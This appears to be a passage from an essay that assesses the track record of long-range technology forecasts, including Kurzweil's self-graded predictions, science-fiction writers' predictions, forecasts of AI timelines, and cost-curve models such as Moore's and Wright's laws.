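On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a set of sceptical forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. One was that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, published the first of his planned yearly reports on their accuracy. A forecaster who commits to grading every forecast each year can't leave out the ones that were wrong, although he still does the grading himself.

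### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil published more dated statements than anyone else in the group, enough for a statistical test. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him a score of 86 percent.

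Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the forecasts judged by people with less stake in the result. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website, graded them too. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the later results.

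| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% (partly correct) | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The gap between 86 and 42 percent comes partly from how people interpret vague predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players clipped to a blouse or sleeve as examples. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras among them. Some of his readings are fair. He had written only that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, and a few military units had them. But in the cases he discusses, he nearly always resolves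 the doubt in his own favour.

He was also lenient about timing. Translating telephones were not on sale in mid-2009 but were by December, and he excused other near misses by saying that he had predicted decades, not years. Yet in an interview with Fortune (2017), he said that 78 percent of the predictions had been right "exactly to the year". When the interviewer asked for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

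Kurzweil had a financial reason to score well. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that the Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training, and that such ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. But people who grade themselves seem generous even without a financial motive. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post on the futurist Andy Hines's website, the writer scored his own forecasts for 2025 as 66 percent correct and another 22 percent "essentially correct".

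The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained about a passage predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, one false and one true, though the true one was hardly a prediction. If a passage contains four independent claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, grading them separately will give an average score of about 70 percent, but the chance that the whole passage is right is only 24 percent.

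This probably explains some of the gap between Armstrong's score for Kurzweil and Luu's, which was much lower at 7 percent. Luu used a different list, from Wikipedia, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Armstrong's is the better guide to the 2009 predictions because it covers the full list and combines the judgements of nine people. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems right for the 2009 predictions but too generous if applied to those for 2019.

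The drop between the two lists could mean that Kurzweil was ten years early. If so, most of his 2019 predictions should be true in 2029. Or he may have thought everything would happen twice as fast as it does, in which case they should come true around 2039, forty years after he wrote. The volunteers who assessed the 2019 predictions were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated presence, and judged them all false. One reader of the 2009 results observed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation. This is surprising because he forecast from hardware trends, but his graph tracked the price of computing and did not measure whether people would want wearable computers.

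### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

A fair test of long-range forecasters needs people who were not picked because their predictions came true. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the research group Arb to examine Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and paid people to score hundreds of predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, as percentages that leave out ambiguous cases.

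| | All predictions | Difficult predictions | Difficult, purely technical and dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 48% (10 of 21) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0 of 1 |

Asimov's best predictions are impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein correctly predicted, among other things, that there would be no time travel.

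Karnofsky thought the record was mediocre but not hopeless, and that modern AI forecasts, which rest on surveys and long reports, should do better than offhand remarks. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. His conclusion is reasonable for Asimov and Clarke, but the last column, the closest match to a dated Singularity forecast, has only 18 predictions. A score near 50 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction looked at the time, which Arb's scorers had to guess decades later.

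The scoring is also uncertain. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, using Arb's rules. Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that ten of the model's predictions matched ones Arb had found, and that the model and Arb gave the same grade to seven of those ten.

Luu was much harsher about futurists in general. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing favourites, and found that all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent of his predictions right and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Gerard O'Neill, whose ideas for space colonies had inspired Drexler, expected many colonies to exist by about 2010. Luu could not score John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler properly because their predictions were too vague. He noticed that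 the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and never studied their own mistakes.

He found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, including the early leaders of Microsoft. This part of his argument is weaker because, as he admits, he picked the successful forecasters from memory, and people often remember forecasters because their forecasts came true.

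### Forecasts of AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction, among experts and non-experts alike, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Vinge had named calendar years to avoid giving dates relative to the present.

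Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's 1999 book. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. With an explicit model, such as Moravec's formula, readers can at least see which assumption to dispute.

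Unlike these studies, the most recent evidence shows most groups of forecasters underestimating the pace of AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd also reported his own prediction that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

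Forecasters in the 1960s expected advances in AI far too early, and those in 2025 expected them too late. A sceptic in 2025 could cite sixty years of premature predictions and still be wrong about the next eighteen months. But Todd's results cover a single boom, and an error over eighteen months is weak evidence about errors over thirty years.

### What a cost curve can predict

Forecasts of prices have a better record, and economists and physicists have measured how good it is. Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected prices for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory. They tested several formulas by "hindcasting". For each past year, they fitted a formula to the data up to that point, forecast the later prices, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Two simple formulas did about equally well. One is a general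 version of Moore's law, in which price falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other comes from Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane factories in the 1930s, and has price falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

Moore: price = *A* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright: price = *B* × (total production)^(−*w*)

If total production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's formula also gives a steady fall in cost over time, with *m* = *wg*. Production of most of the technologies did grow roughly exponentially, so the data could hardly distinguish Wright's formula from Moore's. If Moore's is right, computers improve with time alone, as Moravec assumed in 1998, but if Wright's is right, spending more on computers makes them improve sooner.

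Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of the price as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock. If *K* is the typical size of the shock, *n* the number of years of past data, and *T* the number of years ahead, then in the simplest version:

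typical error = *K* × √(*T* + *T*²/*n*)

The *T* under the root comes from the shocks, which partly cancel. The *T*²/*n* comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tests the approach by hindcasting 53 technologies. Its full model also lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

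To see what the formula means for dates, suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every 19 months on average, and that a typical shock is half a doubling. The shock size is only an illustration. The typical error in the date at which the price reaches a given level is then:

| Years ahead | With 50 years of data | With 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
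| 27 | 5.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 50 | 7.9 years | 13.7 years |

The third row covers the distance from 1998 to 2025. On these assumptions, Moravec's forecast had a roughly two-in-three chance of being within about five years, and it did fall within that range. A five-year error is small compared with the 45 years between the dates implied by different estimates of the brain's computing power, so most of the uncertainty came from those estimates and very little from the trend.

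Kurzweil's chess forecast worked because he could work out when the ratings of chess programs would reach the world champion's. The programs' ratings had been rising by a steady number of points a year, and the champion's rating was public and barely changing. There is no rating scale on which both a computer and "superhuman intelligence" have an agreed position.

A price trend also does not show how people will use a technology once it is cheap. Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. The formula accounts for random variation around a steady rate, but not for a change in the cause of the trend, as happened with von Foerster's forecast when families became smaller. The technologies that researchers can test are also mostly ones successful enough for someone to have recorded their prices.

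### What a correct date is worth

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and mainly found that it is hard to learn much from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, and for some of the precise ones nobody could find the facts needed to check them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy.

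How well a set of forecasts scores depends a lot on whether the forecasters' confidence is taken into account. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous book of professional forecasts from 1967, got about 45 percent right, according to a study that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both discuss. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90 to 95 percent sure of each forecast and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thought 45 percent was respectable for interesting predictions, however sure Kahn and Wiener had been. They can both be right, because the 45 percent matters for deciding whether to read such a book, and the gap between confidence and accuracy matters for deciding whether to bet on it.

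If a superhuman machine arrives in 2029, how much credit Vinge deserves will depend partly on how many other people had guessed a date. If twenty people each picked a year of the twenty-first century at random, the chance that at least one of them would land within five years of the true date is about 90 percent. Vinge did not guess at random, and he published his reasons, but many AI forecasters since the 1950s have also had reasons, and most of their dates passed and were forgotten.

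Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil also could not be counted as separate successes alongside Vinge, because all four relied on the same hardware trend. Vinge took the trend from Moravec's book, Bostrom used Moravec's work on the retina, and Kurzweil used Moravec's price data. If the trend had stopped in 2002, all four would have been wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that his percentages have the same problem, because a forecaster can turn Moore's law into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and phones, and be marked correct several times for a single insight.

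A date can also be correct by accident. Luu gives a small example from Dixon, who correctly predicted that people would back up their files over the internet. Dixon reasoned that copying a hard drive would take thousands of floppy disks, but larger portable disks were already on sale, and people chose online backup because it was convenient.

Checking the intermediate steps is the best protection against this. Vinge was right that automation would reach higher-level work, but amplifying human intelligence has not proved the easier route, as he expected. Brain implants are rare, while AI systems prove theorems largely by themselves. Moravec's steps were less accurate than his date, because abstract reasoning came before lizard-like robots rather than after them. Neither man foresaw how much companies would decide to spend on computing, which would have required predicting investors' behavior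 as well as progress in chips.
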